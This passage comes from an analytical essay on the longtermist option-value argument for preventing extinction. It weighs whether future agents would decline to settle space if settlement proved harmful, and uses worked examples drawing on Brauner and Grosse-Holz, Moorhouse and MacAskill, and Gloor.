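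Brauner and Grosse-Holz still expect settlement to be positive on most views that care about welfare. They argue that agents in good futures would devote many resources to producing value as efficiently as possible, while agents in indifferent futures would devote hardly any to producing disvalue, so indifferent futures should be much nearer to zero in value. This argument works only if value and disvalue are about equally easy to produce. If a good life requires freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety together, but a terrible life requires only agony, an indifferent civilisation could accidentally produce a great deal of disvalue and almost no value. Even if value and disvalue are equally easy to produce, the argument fails on disvalue-focused views, which hold that happy lives do little to make up for suffering elsewhere.

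### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people will reach good values. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value open to humanity. Such a future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people will aim at the good in a similar way.

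In the strong form of convergence, most people with power (*widespread*) arrive at the correct moral view (*accurate*) and act on it (*motivational*).

Deferral depends on future people wanting whatever turns out to be best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. People who want the good *de re* are attached to a particular thing they believe is good. Suppose that Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. Her motivation is *de dicto* if she would change course after learning that something else was better, and *de re* if she would carry on. A civilisation of people with *de re* motivation could discover that settlement was terrible and go ahead anyway, because they had wanted to settle all along.

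Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today lean towards the first kind. Many would see no sense in reflecting on the good, or would regard their more reflective self as an unwelcome stranger. Better advisers may not change this. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken, and people with superintelligent AI advisers could do the same. Even a sound argument would not always persuade the people who heard it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the problem to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

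They conclude that full convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. However, their standard is much stricter than deferral requires. Suppose two people must agree on twenty open moral questions to recognise the same future as near-best, and after reflection they have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each. They would agree on all twenty only about 1.2% of the time. If the decision about settlement depended on just three of those questions, they would agree on all three about 51% of the time. A civilisation with a slightly wrong theory of welfare would probably still notice that it was about to fill a galaxy with misery.

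### Agreement so far

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is weak evidence of where reflection would lead, because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied desires will both want to cure malaria. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody desired much, and the second would see little value in that.

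Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after long pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and the Church dropped the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two walkers who set off from the same place in directions ten degrees apart. After ten metres they are less than two metres apart, but after a hundred miles they are about 17 miles apart.

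Survey evidence on whether values are converging is mixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, which finds that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise, and later from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) compared survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, above all on tolerance and self-expression. Both findings can be true, because societies moving in the same direction still grow apart if those ahead move faster.

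Neither finding shows how reflection affects people's values, since most people who answer surveys have not spent long examining theirs. A better test would give people with different initial views the same facts and arguments over a long period, then measure whether their views on questions such as population ethics had moved closer together. Even that test would cover only the early stages of a much longer process of reflection.

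The record of moral progress is a little more encouraging, since most people today think that the abolition of slavery and the spread of civil rights were improvements. But modern values shaped their judgement, so they would probably approve of the course history took. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several explanations for the trend under which it might not continue. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. These values may also suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once machines do the work.

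Moral progress has also depended on victims being able to protest. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day can't do that. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never come to exist can't object to not existing. These groups' interests matter most in a decision about settlement, so future people would make that decision without the kind of protest that drove much past progress.

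### With moral facts and without them

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against full convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, there are moral truths for everyone to converge on, but these might look very strange to us, and people might not want to follow them. Some philosophers hold that believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. In that case, people could protect their current desires by refusing to learn what is wrong, much as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others hold that moral belief need not motivate anyone, in which case future people could all know the moral truth and ignore it.

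If there are no such facts, morality and desire are closer together, but there is less reason to expect different people to converge. On the subjectivist view that Moorhouse and MacAskill examine, the right outcome for each person is the one that an idealised version of that person would prefer. People may idealise themselves differently, depending on how much weight they give first intuitions, how far they pursue simplicity, and whether they remove every inconsistency. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

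A participant in the online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms* is more hopeful, and gives the example of a Catholic and a utilitarian who values only pleasure. Their present ideals conflict, but the commenter thinks that Catholicism is false and would not survive ideal reflection, so the preferences the two would have after such reflection need not conflict. The commenter expects a lot of convergence, but admits that people will dispute how much moral disagreement resembles this case. The example works because the Catholic's ideals depend on a factual claim about God. It is less helpful for a dispute about whether a billion happy lives can make up for one life of torture, where both sides may have all their facts right.

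The dilemma makes it harder to justify trusting human descendants but not aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that shared human nature constrains people's values too loosely to make them converge on exactly the same narrow target. If people do converge, the cause is probably something that would also affect other kinds of mind, such as the strength of the arguments or the felt quality of good experiences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, suppose that the preferences we would have after reflection may depend partly on human culture and the human brain, which would give human descendants an advantage.

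People might also never reach the conditions in which convergence could help. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the obstacles *blockers*. These include extinction, a future shaped by evolutionary forces without anyone choosing it, false ideas that spread so well that nobody can escape them, and early lock-in that prevents later people from bringing about a very good future even if they try. Each would also remove the option to stop.

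### Do the rich run out of selfish wants?

One argument for optimism does not depend on people becoming any kinder. MacAskill and Assadi set it out in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Suppose that a person's utility is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on self-interested goods and y is spending on moral ones. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, so f is strictly concave, while g is roughly linear. As people become richer, another unit spent on themselves does less and less for them, until they get more out of spending it on moral goods. From then on, all additional wealth goes to moral goods.

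Suppose, for instance, that f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million. The marginal benefits of the two kinds of spending are equal once someone has spent a million dollars on themselves, so they spend anything beyond that on moral goods. Someone with half a million dollars spends all of it on themselves, someone with two million spends half on moral goods, and someone with a billion spends 99.9% on moral goods. If future people are billions of times richer than we are, even a weak moral preference could direct most of their resources.

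MacAskill and Assadi accept that most resources will probably go to preferences that don't level off, but deny that these have to be moral preferences. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Such a preference need only be slightly stronger than the moral one to displace it entirely. Suppose we add to the example that each dollar spent on galaxies pleases the owner 10% more than a dollar spent on moral goods. The owner then spends everything after the first $909,000 or so on galaxies, and nothing on moral goods at any level of wealth.

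A group's wants can be unlimited even when each member's wants level off. For example, someone who wants to be the richest person will stop caring about more money once they are, but if many people want this, they can compete for ever. People who do spend on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

Moorhouse and MacAskill look at how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence against the argument. Some billionaires may be saving to give more later, which an annual figure would miss. But they could hardly spend all their money on personal comforts, so if the model described them well, one would expect them to give away much more than 6%.

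The argument also applies differently to refusing to settle other galaxies than to deciding how to use resources. If people who are satisfied with what they have come to think that settlement is wrong, they lose little by acting on that view. People who want as many galaxies as possible would have to give up more than any other moral demand could require.

### Moral trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is partial convergence combined with trade. Only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, would reach the correct view and want to devote most of their resources to it. They would then bargain with everyone else. For example, most people might want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority takes this galaxy and the minority takes the rest, both get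 nearly everything they want.

Groups can trade whenever they care about different places or times, or have different attitudes to risk. Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy two groups, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings with both. Advanced AI could also make it easier to find bargains and enforce contracts.

Trade works badly between groups that all want as much as possible of the same thing. Followers of two religions who agree on the supreme importance of worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Altruists would probably be over-represented among people whose wants have no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about ten in a thousand of the people with such wants will be. Even so, altruists would hold only a small share of resources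 before trade began.

Threats are the weak point of this route. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her. Threats can do great damage even if carrying them out takes few resources. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause agony does 50 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If 2% of all resources went to carrying out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh the good done by using the other 98% well.

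How much it matters whether future people hold good values and act on them depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish views on which a future's value has an upper limit from views on which value keeps growing with resources. They also distinguish views that add goods and bads into one total from views that total them separately. If the separate totals each have a limit, a vast future could reach both limits.

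| Correct moral view | Chance of a mostly great future through trade if some threats are carried out | The same if threats are prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, one total, bads not especially weighty | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, one total, bads very weighty | Unlikely | Good |
| Upper limit, separate totals | Unlikely | Good |
| No upper limit, bads not especially weighty | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others |
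| No upper limit, bads very weighty | Unlikely | Unlikely |

They are not confident that any legal system could reliably prevent threats and be acceptable to everyone. Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, because the correct view may then have no one to bargain for it, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example that most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best goods money can buy.

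MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will in expectation achieve 5–10% of the value it could. He once put the figure below 1%. The estimate leaves s-risks aside, which he acknowledges in the summary is a big caveat. The 5–10% figure is an average over futures, not the probability of a good one. An average of 7% could come from a 7% chance of a near-best future and otherwise nothing of value, or from the certainty of a fairly good future that wasted most of its opportunities. He and Moorhouse give no probability for full convergence.

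Trade helps some minorities more than others in the decision about settlement. A group that wants a distant galaxy can buy one, but a group that wants nobody to settle anywhere would have to buy out everyone else. The second group could more easily pay settlers to treat their digital workers well. Trade therefore adds more to option value in the wide sense, which includes settling differently, than in the narrow sense, which covers only the option to stop.

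### The exchanges of March 2025

Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which several participants discussed convergence. MacAskill began by saying that nobody should rely on it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked what "convergence" meant, since lock-in could also make everyone agree without anyone having reasoned well. MacAskill replied that he meant people would hold correct views on everything that matters significantly and be motivated to act on them.

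Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and anti-realist, expected people to agree eventually that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when the sacrifice is small enough. He also expected continuing disagreement about population ethics, whether nature matters in itself, and which beings are conscious. Giving painkillers to farm animals takes little sacrifice, but using the option to stop would mean giving up the rest of the universe, so even the agreement he expected might never lead anyone to use it.

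A forum user called OscarD argued for optimism. Factory farming persists because ending it has costs, and once hardly anyone eats animals, people will no longer need to justify the practice to themselves, so their moral views will change too. Global culture is becoming more uniform, and better reasoning will remove disagreements that depend on mistakes. Very rational people might also treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and defer to a survey of everybody's views, so they would act alike even if their intuitions still differed. Tremlett was more worried about which views people might come to agree on. The religions that have spread furthest tend to reject rivals and seek converts, and moral views could win out for the same reason.

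Tyler John, a grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, gave the most pessimistic numbers. He expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value, because he thought that his exact values were almost unique. When MacAskill asked for the chance that people would simply converge on what is right, John offered an off-the-cuff calculation:

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

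The first term is the chance that people happen to end up with his tastes. In the second, 10⁻⁴ is the chance that some form of moral or theistic realism is true, and the other factors are the chances that conditions allow convergence, that convergence happens before other values lock in, and that people are strongly motivated by it. Nearly all the pessimism comes from the 10⁻⁴. Someone who gave realism a 10% chance and accepted the other factors would get about 0.24%, a thousand times higher.

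MacAskill also asked whether a sizeable minority might come to share John's values. John allowed a 1 in 30 chance that people who care about pleasure and know the facts all reach much the same view, and supposed that 1 in 20 of the elite would become such people. This gives them an expected 1/600 of all resources. If they produced value in proportion to their resources, this possibility alone would be worth about 1,700 times John's original estimate for the entire future. John said it made him a bit less pessimistic. The calculation shows how sensitive very low estimates are to small chances of being wrong. John put the chance of a suitably ideal system of trade at 1 in 20 and doubted that it would help him much, because he wants stars and others will want them too.

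### Trusting values that differ from one's own

A person might defer without expecting values to converge. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, argues that trying to change society's long-run values is unlikely to be a reasonable goal, mainly because success would not be especially desirable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Christiano thinks we should have some sympathy for the values of future agents who have reflected, even if those values overlap little with ours. One reason is strategic, since people with different values do better by cooperating than by each trying to bind the future. Another is that some of our judgements are personal quirks, which we should be willing to give up.

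This lowers the standard that future agents have to meet. If part of my outlook is an accident of upbringing, then by my own standards nothing is lost if they disagree with that part. But Christiano's reasons apply to values that people have reflected on, and give little support to the values of a civilisation that has not reflected on them.

In another post from 2013, *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that people whose lives matter bargain for their own benefit and so create a world that is good to live in. The second is that some future people have altruistic values broadly like ours and use their influence well. History gives the first reason some support, since most people who made the world richer were trying to enrich themselves or their families. But bargaining protects only those who take part in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point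 out that self-interested people might create servants with bad lives if that were useful, so the interests of powerless beings depend mostly on the altruists.

Christiano thinks that altruists will do well partly because patient people accumulate influence. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of the argument. It questions whether people who share our values will have disproportionate influence, and whether they would succeed in making the future go well if they had it. The paper concludes that we should be deeply uncertain, meaning that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

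This kind of uncertainty makes it hard to put a single value on deferral. Suppose we know only that future agents would refuse a bad settlement 10% to 70% of the time and a good one 0% to 30% of the time. In the 60/40 example, deferral could then be anywhere from 13.2 units worse than settling now to 33.6 units better.

### Why unusual moral views gain less

Future agents who reflect carefully and act unselfishly can still do the opposite of what a particular person would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this reduces option value for anyone whose preferences, after reflection, are likely to be partly opposed to most other people's. Their example is the writer Brian Tomasik, who thinks there might be suffering in fundamental physics. He expects that even if future generations came to care about this too, they would be more likely to make physics livelier, which he would oppose.

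Suppose future agents always reach and carry out the verdict on settlement that most people would endorse after reflection. Let q be the chance that this verdict matches the one you would reach, and assume q is the same whether settlement is good or bad by your standards. Then r = q and w = 1 − q, and at the original odds deferral is worth 108q − 48.

| Chance of agreement (q) | Value of deferral |
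|---|---|
| 95% | 54.6 |
| 80% | 38.4 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 30% | −15.6 |

Deferral is better than settling now only if q is above about 56%. For a pessimist with the reversed odds, who compares deferral with an empty universe, the threshold is about 64%. The agents in this example are ideally wise and well coordinated, so only moral disagreement can cause a shortfall.

An unusual view may become common, as opposition to slavery did, and an early opponent of slavery would have been right to trust later generations on that subject. The value of deferring therefore depends on whether the disagreement would survive reflection on both sides, and people with unusual views differ about this. At the symposium, St Jules said he was close to certain that creating a happy being has no value in itself, and that he expected to keep this intuition after reflection and give up others first. OscarD asked how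 anyone could be so sure, given the difficulty of population ethics and the weakness of human minds. If OscarD is right, St Jules has more to learn from later generations than he thinks, and deferral is more valuable to him.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that people with very stable moral views gain less from deferral, because few moral discoveries would change their minds. They can still benefit from learning facts. A person who is certain that only suffering matters may not know whether digital minds can suffer, and future agents could find out. The discovery would help that person only if the agents who made it cared enough about the suffering to stop it.

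## Why most of the option value lies in the better futures

In the 60/40 example, the option to stop is worth 48r, where r is the chance that future agents refrain from a bad settlement. This ignores good settlements that they wrongly refuse. The example has only one bad case, so r can't vary with how bad settlement would be, but in reality it probably does. On the whole, the agents most likely to refrain would also do the least harm if they went ahead.

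Suppose that the loss of 120 in the bad case is an average over two equally likely kinds of agent. Careful altruists would always refrain, though they would cause a loss of 20 if they went ahead. Indifferent agents, who neither seek nor oppose what we would value on reflection, would never refrain and would cause a loss of 220. The average r is 0.5 and the average loss is still 120, so the formula values the option at 24 units. But the option only avoids the loss of 20 in the 20% of all futures where careful altruists are in charge, so it is really worth 4 units.

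### The argument in steps

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from reasoning of this kind that only the relatively good futures contain option value. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents will give up settlement on moral grounds only if they have fairly good values, are fairly unselfish and can coordinate.
2. If such agents settled space anyway, they would probably do it fairly well.
3. Most expected disvalue lies in futures that indifferent or malevolent agents control. (Malevolent agents want some others to suffer or be dominated.)
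4. Indifferent and malevolent agents would not give up settlement to prevent that disvalue.
5. So the option to stop leaves most of the expected disvalue in place.

The claims about who would refrain follow from the conditions that agents must meet to stop, and few people would dispute them. The argument depends more on two claims about harm, that decent agents would settle decently and that most of the disvalue comes from the others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the second claim plausible and don't try to prove it.

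Their December 2018 article quotes an earlier essay that makes a similar argument, Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). Gloor was answering people who thought that even a 1% to 20% credence in views that prize very good futures was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. They reasoned that humanity should survive first and leave the moral philosophy to its descendants. Gloor objects that this plan ensures that people act on a disvalue-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful and modest altruists are in charge.

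In Gloor's version, most expected suffering comes from futures that pass a point of no return by accident, after which compassionate people no longer have control. Gloor lists hatred, sadism and indifference among the past causes of large-scale suffering, but also Darwinian competition, economic competition and war, which can do terrible harm that nobody chose. The claim about where disvalue lies is easier to accept when it covers futures that no one steers as well as those that bad agents control. Gloor also thinks that people today may be better placed to prevent such accidents than later generations, for whom it could be too late.

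Settling space too early could be an accident of this kind. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth). The guide points out that civilisations that spread out before they have reflected together may end up too far apart to coordinate. Each settlement might later regret the expansion but be unable to stop the others.

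Rozendal adds that decent agents would usually have a better option than stopping. The excerpt *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* considers descendants who might choose to end humanity for altruistic reasons. They would have to be wise and powerful enough to do so without making matters worse, yet unable to improve the future significantly otherwise. Rozendal accepts that this could happen, but only in fringe cases. Giving up settlement is much milder than extinction, so its conditions are less strict. Still, a civilisation that could enforce a ban on settlement everywhere could probably also regulate how settlers treat their animals and digital workers, and might well prefer to do that.

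A terrible outcome is itself evidence about the agents living in it. The 2023 forum post that collected these arguments suggests that if the inhabitants of a dystopia had the ability and the motivation to stop, their world would probably not be so dystopian. Suppose that half of all possible civilisations are fit to stop, and that 2% of these and 25% of the others end up on course for a terrible future. Only about 7% of the civilisations on that course are fit to stop.

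One reader of the post asked for a narrower title, saying people would take the post as a case against keeping options open in general. The complaint is fair, because the argument shows only that preventing extinction is a poor way to keep the option to stop, since survival alone doesn't put the right agents in charge.

### Four possible futures

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate their argument in a note, with numbers they say are made up. In their example, a person thinks that after ideal reflection they would be equally likely to hold a disvalue-focused view or a "balanced" view that also values creating good things. The person also thinks that indifferent agents and good agents are equally likely to control the future, where good agents have exactly the preferences the person would have after reflection. If the two questions are independent, each combination has a 25% chance. The table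 gives the value of settlement in each.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10 (0 with the option to stop) |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average is −3.75. With it, good agents will decline to settle if the disvalue-focused view is right, which changes that outcome from −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5 units. The expected loss, which counts the three bad outcomes in full and the good one as zero, is 28.75 units, so the option removes less than 9% of it. The rest of the loss comes from futures with indifferent agents, who settle anyway.

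This result depends heavily on the gap between −10 and −100. If settlement by good agents were also worth −100 on the disvalue-focused view, the option would be worth 25 units and remove nearly half of the expected loss.

Averaging over moral views also requires a common unit, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare how much is at stake on different views. Doubling the disvalue-focused figures lowers the average to −31.25, while halving them raises it to 10, so the verdict on survival depends on the unit. The option's share of the loss, however, is between 8% and 9% in both cases.

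Greater optimism about future agents makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose the four values stay the same but the chance that future agents are good varies.

| Chance of good agents | Value of settlement without the option | Value of the option | Share of expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −42.75 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 50% | −3.75 | 2.5 | 9% |
| 90% | 35.25 | 4.5 | 46% |
| 99% | 44.0 | 4.95 | 90% |

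At 99%, the option removes nearly all of the expected loss, but only because there is little left to remove. With these numbers, the option is never worth more than 5 units. It changes survival from worse than an empty universe to better only if the chance of good agents is between about 51% and 54%.

### Why the average chance of stopping misleads

A little probability theory shows what goes wrong when people estimate option value from an average. (This is a restatement, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't use it.) Let L be the loss that settlement would cause in a given future, or zero if settlement would be good there. Let r be the chance that the agents in that future would refrain if settlement were bad. If agents never refuse a good settlement, the option is worth the expected value of r times L, which is

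E[rL] = E[r]E[L] + Cov(r, L).

The naive estimate, E[r]E[L], is the average chance of stopping multiplied by the average loss. Adding the covariance of r and L corrects this estimate. The covariance is negative if r tends to be low where L is high.

In the four-futures example, r is 1 for good agents and 0 for indifferent agents, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the expected loss of 28.75 gives a naive estimate of about 14.4. The true figure is 2.5, so the covariance between r and L is about −11.9. Their correlation is only moderate, at −0.58, but the covariance cancels more than four-fifths of the naive estimate because a single future, in which nobody would stop, accounts for 87% of the expected loss.

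The value of the option therefore depends on how much of the expected loss lies in futures with agents fit to stop, and the proportion of such futures is a poor guide to it. Here, they make up 50% of futures but contain under 9% of the expected loss.

The covariance can be positive. Kinder agents are more likely to refrain and would do less harm, which lowers the covariance, but differences in power may raise it, because a rich and well-coordinated civilisation can settle more of space and enforce a ban more reliably than a poor and divided one. Suppose that weak civilisations would cause a loss of 10 units and refrain 10% of the time, and that equally common strong ones would cause a loss of 100 and refrain 50% of the time. The naive estimate is 16.5 units, but the option is worth 25.5.

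The argument works only if harm depends more on differences in values than on differences in power. I think it probably does, because any civilisation able to settle other star systems must be quite powerful, but its values could be almost anything.

### The estimate of 0.07

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modeled these considerations. With a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, in arbitrary units, they got an option value of 0.07. Their article doesn't give the shape of the distribution or how often agents refrain, so this number means little until we compare it with something.

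A natural benchmark is a flawless option, which would turn every negative outcome into zero. Suppose that the value of the future follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The interval then implies a standard deviation σ of 0.9/1.645, or about 0.55, and a flawless option is worth

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.22.

The modelled option captures about a third of the value of a flawless one. Under a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, which has the same 90% interval, the flawless option is worth 0.25, and the modelled option's 0.07 is 28% of that. Both shares are well above the 9% in the four-futures example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the option value small in their summary but "fairly moderate" where they report the model, and the second description fits the model better.

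The same option value of 0.07 could come from very different agents. Under the normal distribution, they could refrain in 32% of bad futures regardless of severity, or only in the mildest 62%. In the second case, someone who knew only that agents would refrain in 62% of bad futures would think the option almost twice as valuable as it is.

A 90% interval also doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and people who worry about s-risks are mainly worried about outcomes in this tail. Under a normal distribution, the worst 5% contribute about a quarter of the expected loss. If their average value were −10 instead, a flawless option would be worth about 0.66. If agents never stop in such extreme futures, and the actual option's value of 0.07 comes entirely from milder ones, the actual option would capture only about a tenth of the flawless value.

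### Doubt about morality and doubt about the agents

The option's value to someone also depends on why they are unsure about the future. Suppose Mira and Tom each think settlement is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Mira trusts future agents to reflect carefully and act on their conclusions, but she doesn't know whether reflection would lead her to a disvalue-focused view. Tom is sure of his values but doesn't know whether future agents will be altruistic. He thinks settlement will be worth +100 if they are and −100 if they aren't.

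Both put the expected value of settlement at zero, with the same spread of outcomes. For Mira, the option is worth 50 units, because future agents will work out which moral view is right and stay at home if settlement is bad. For Tom, it is worth nothing, because any future agents who have a moral reason to stop would ignore it.

The option would be worth just as much to Mira if her doubt were an empirical one that altruistic agents could settle, such as whether digital minds can suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say there is more option value if a person's doubts about the future are mainly moral rather than empirical. This isn't quite the right distinction, and their own list of favourable conditions includes future agents who understand the world much better than we do.

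Deferring a decision helps with questions that future agents could answer and would act on, but not with doubts about the agents themselves. Tom's doubt will eventually go away too, since everyone will find out whether the agents are selfish, but selfish agents who learn this have no reason to give up settlement. The person in the four-futures example has both Mira's doubt and Tom's, and Tom's accounts for most of the expected loss.

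Gloor seems to disagree with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about moral uncertainty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deferral has a lot of option value for someone who is unsure whether to accept a disvalue-focused view. Gloor thinks the argument is much weaker for this person than for someone who has ruled out such views but is unsure about other moral questions. Someone who can't decide whether happiness or knowledge matters more has a simple reason to keep humanity alive, because extinction would lose both. But a person who may turn out to care mainly about preventing suffering has to consider that survival also makes terrible futures possible, and that most of these would come about without anyone choosing them after careful thought.

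The disagreement is mostly about what future agents will be like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe someone who, like Mira, is generally optimistic about them. Gloor doubts that long and careful reflection is even the most likely outcome. Someone could accept both positions and think that the option is worth a lot if the agents are good, but that we can't count on their being good.

### Futures between the best and the worst

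The four-futures example divides agents into those who share our reflected preferences exactly and those who don't share them at all. Real civilisations would mostly fall in between, and much of the option value could lie in these intermediate cases.

Suppose the quality of future agents, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The loss from settlement is 100(1 − x), so the best agents do no harm and the worst do 100 units. If the chance of refraining, r, equals x, the option is worth the average of 100x(1 − x), or about 16.7 units out of an expected loss of 50. Agents of middling quality contribute the most, because they would do considerable harm but have a reasonable chance of refraining. The best agents contribute almost nothing, because their settlements would do hardly any harm.

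The option is worth much less if agents must pass a high threshold before they can refrain at all, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think. If r is 1 for agents above 0.8 and 0 for everyone else, the option is worth only 2 units. One civilisation in five would refrain, but this would remove just 4% of the expected loss.

How much of the option value lies in the best futures therefore depends on whether the ability to stop comes gradually or all at once. Coordination is probably close to all-or-nothing, since a ban fails if even one party defects. Motivation seems more gradual, since a civilisation that cares a little about suffering might refuse the worst settlement schemes but approve the merely bad ones, much as countries today ban some farming practices and allow others. It would then be most likely to refuse where the loss was greatest, which would make the covariance less negative.

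### How harmful is indifference?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim that most disvalue comes from indifferent or malevolent agents, and that on most moral views indifferent futures lie much closer to zero than good ones. These claims are compatible, because a small loss can still be most of the total loss. In their table, settlement by indifferent agents is worth −5 on the balanced view and −100 on the disvalue-focused one. A person certain of the balanced view would expect settlement to be worth 47.5. The option would be worth nothing to them, but they would hardly need it because their expected loss would be only 2.5. The concentration of option value in the better futures therefore matters mainly to people who give disvalue-focused views substantial weight.

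This point would matter to more people if indifference did more harm. In a forum discussion of the article, *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a commenter challenged the assumption that the side effects of indifference on powerless beings average out to zero. People are mostly indifferent to chickens, and this has led to severe confinement, disease, and breeding for productivity that causes chronic pain. The commenter thought that red junglefowl, the chickens' wild relatives, probably have better lives. Digital minds might fare worse in a similar way if their owners designed them for one set of conditions and then used them in harsher ones.

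One author replied that the relevant comparison is with never creating such minds, so even minds working in harsh conditions could have lives worth living on balance. The author agreed that this part of the article was speculative and that others could easily reach a different conclusion. The treatment of chickens does seem to be better evidence than an assumption of zero, because it is a real case in which people with other priorities had almost complete control over the lives of billions of animals. Digital minds may turn out to be quite different, though.

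Konstantin Pilz takes nearly the opposite view in a critique written with Bergman and other colleagues for a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in criticising influential claims. Pilz expects AI systems that explicitly pursue value to produce astronomical amounts of it, and systems that don't to produce comparatively little value or disvalue. A system that explicitly pursued disvalue would be far worse than a civilisation that spread wild animals to other planets, but Pilz finds such a system very hard to imagine.

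If this is right, indifferent agents cause much less of the expected loss, and rare malevolent agents cause a larger share of it. This would make people more optimistic about survival without making the option to stop any more useful. Suppose that one future in a thousand has malevolent agents who cause a loss of 100,000 units, which is an expected loss of 100, and that all other bad futures together contribute an expected loss of 20. Even if agents used the option to stop in all the other bad futures, they would remove only 20 of the 120 units of expected loss.

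### Good agents who do great harm

The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that agents fit to decide against settling space would settle it fairly well if they went ahead. Gloor discusses several ways well-meaning agents could cause vast suffering. They might, for instance, fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out insect-like digital minds that they would later have come to care about. People who value life and consciousness might run simulations of nature for their beauty, or fill virtual worlds with characters who can feel pain. An attempt to create as many happy minds as possible could produce enormous numbers of minds that aren't reliably happy.

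Agents who never discover such a mistake have no reason to stop, so the option is worth nothing in their future. If they discover it in time, the option could be worth a lot even if the mistake was unlikely, because they are able and willing to prevent a very large loss. Suppose that, in the four-futures example, good agents with a balanced view have a 10% chance of making a mistake that turns +100 into −100. If they always discover it before settling, the option is worth 5 units instead of 2.5. If they discover it half the time, the option is worth 3.75.

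Good agents may also settle space and lose control of their settlements a thousand years later. Gloor notes that, on a strongly disvalue-focused view, a small paradise confined to Earth may be better than one that spans galaxies, because expansion carries risks. If good agents with such a view foresee a 30% chance that indifferent agents will take over their settlements, the value of settling falls from −10 to −37. The value of the option to decline then more than triples, from 2.5 units to 9.25, or about a quarter of the expected loss. This increase requires only that good agents expect some of their successors to be worse than they are.

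The same possibility counts against relying on survival to keep the option available. A commenter on the 2023 post wrote that option value also entails "option disvalue", since people who survive keep the option of losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. If careful agents put off the decision for centuries, careless ones might replace them before it is made.

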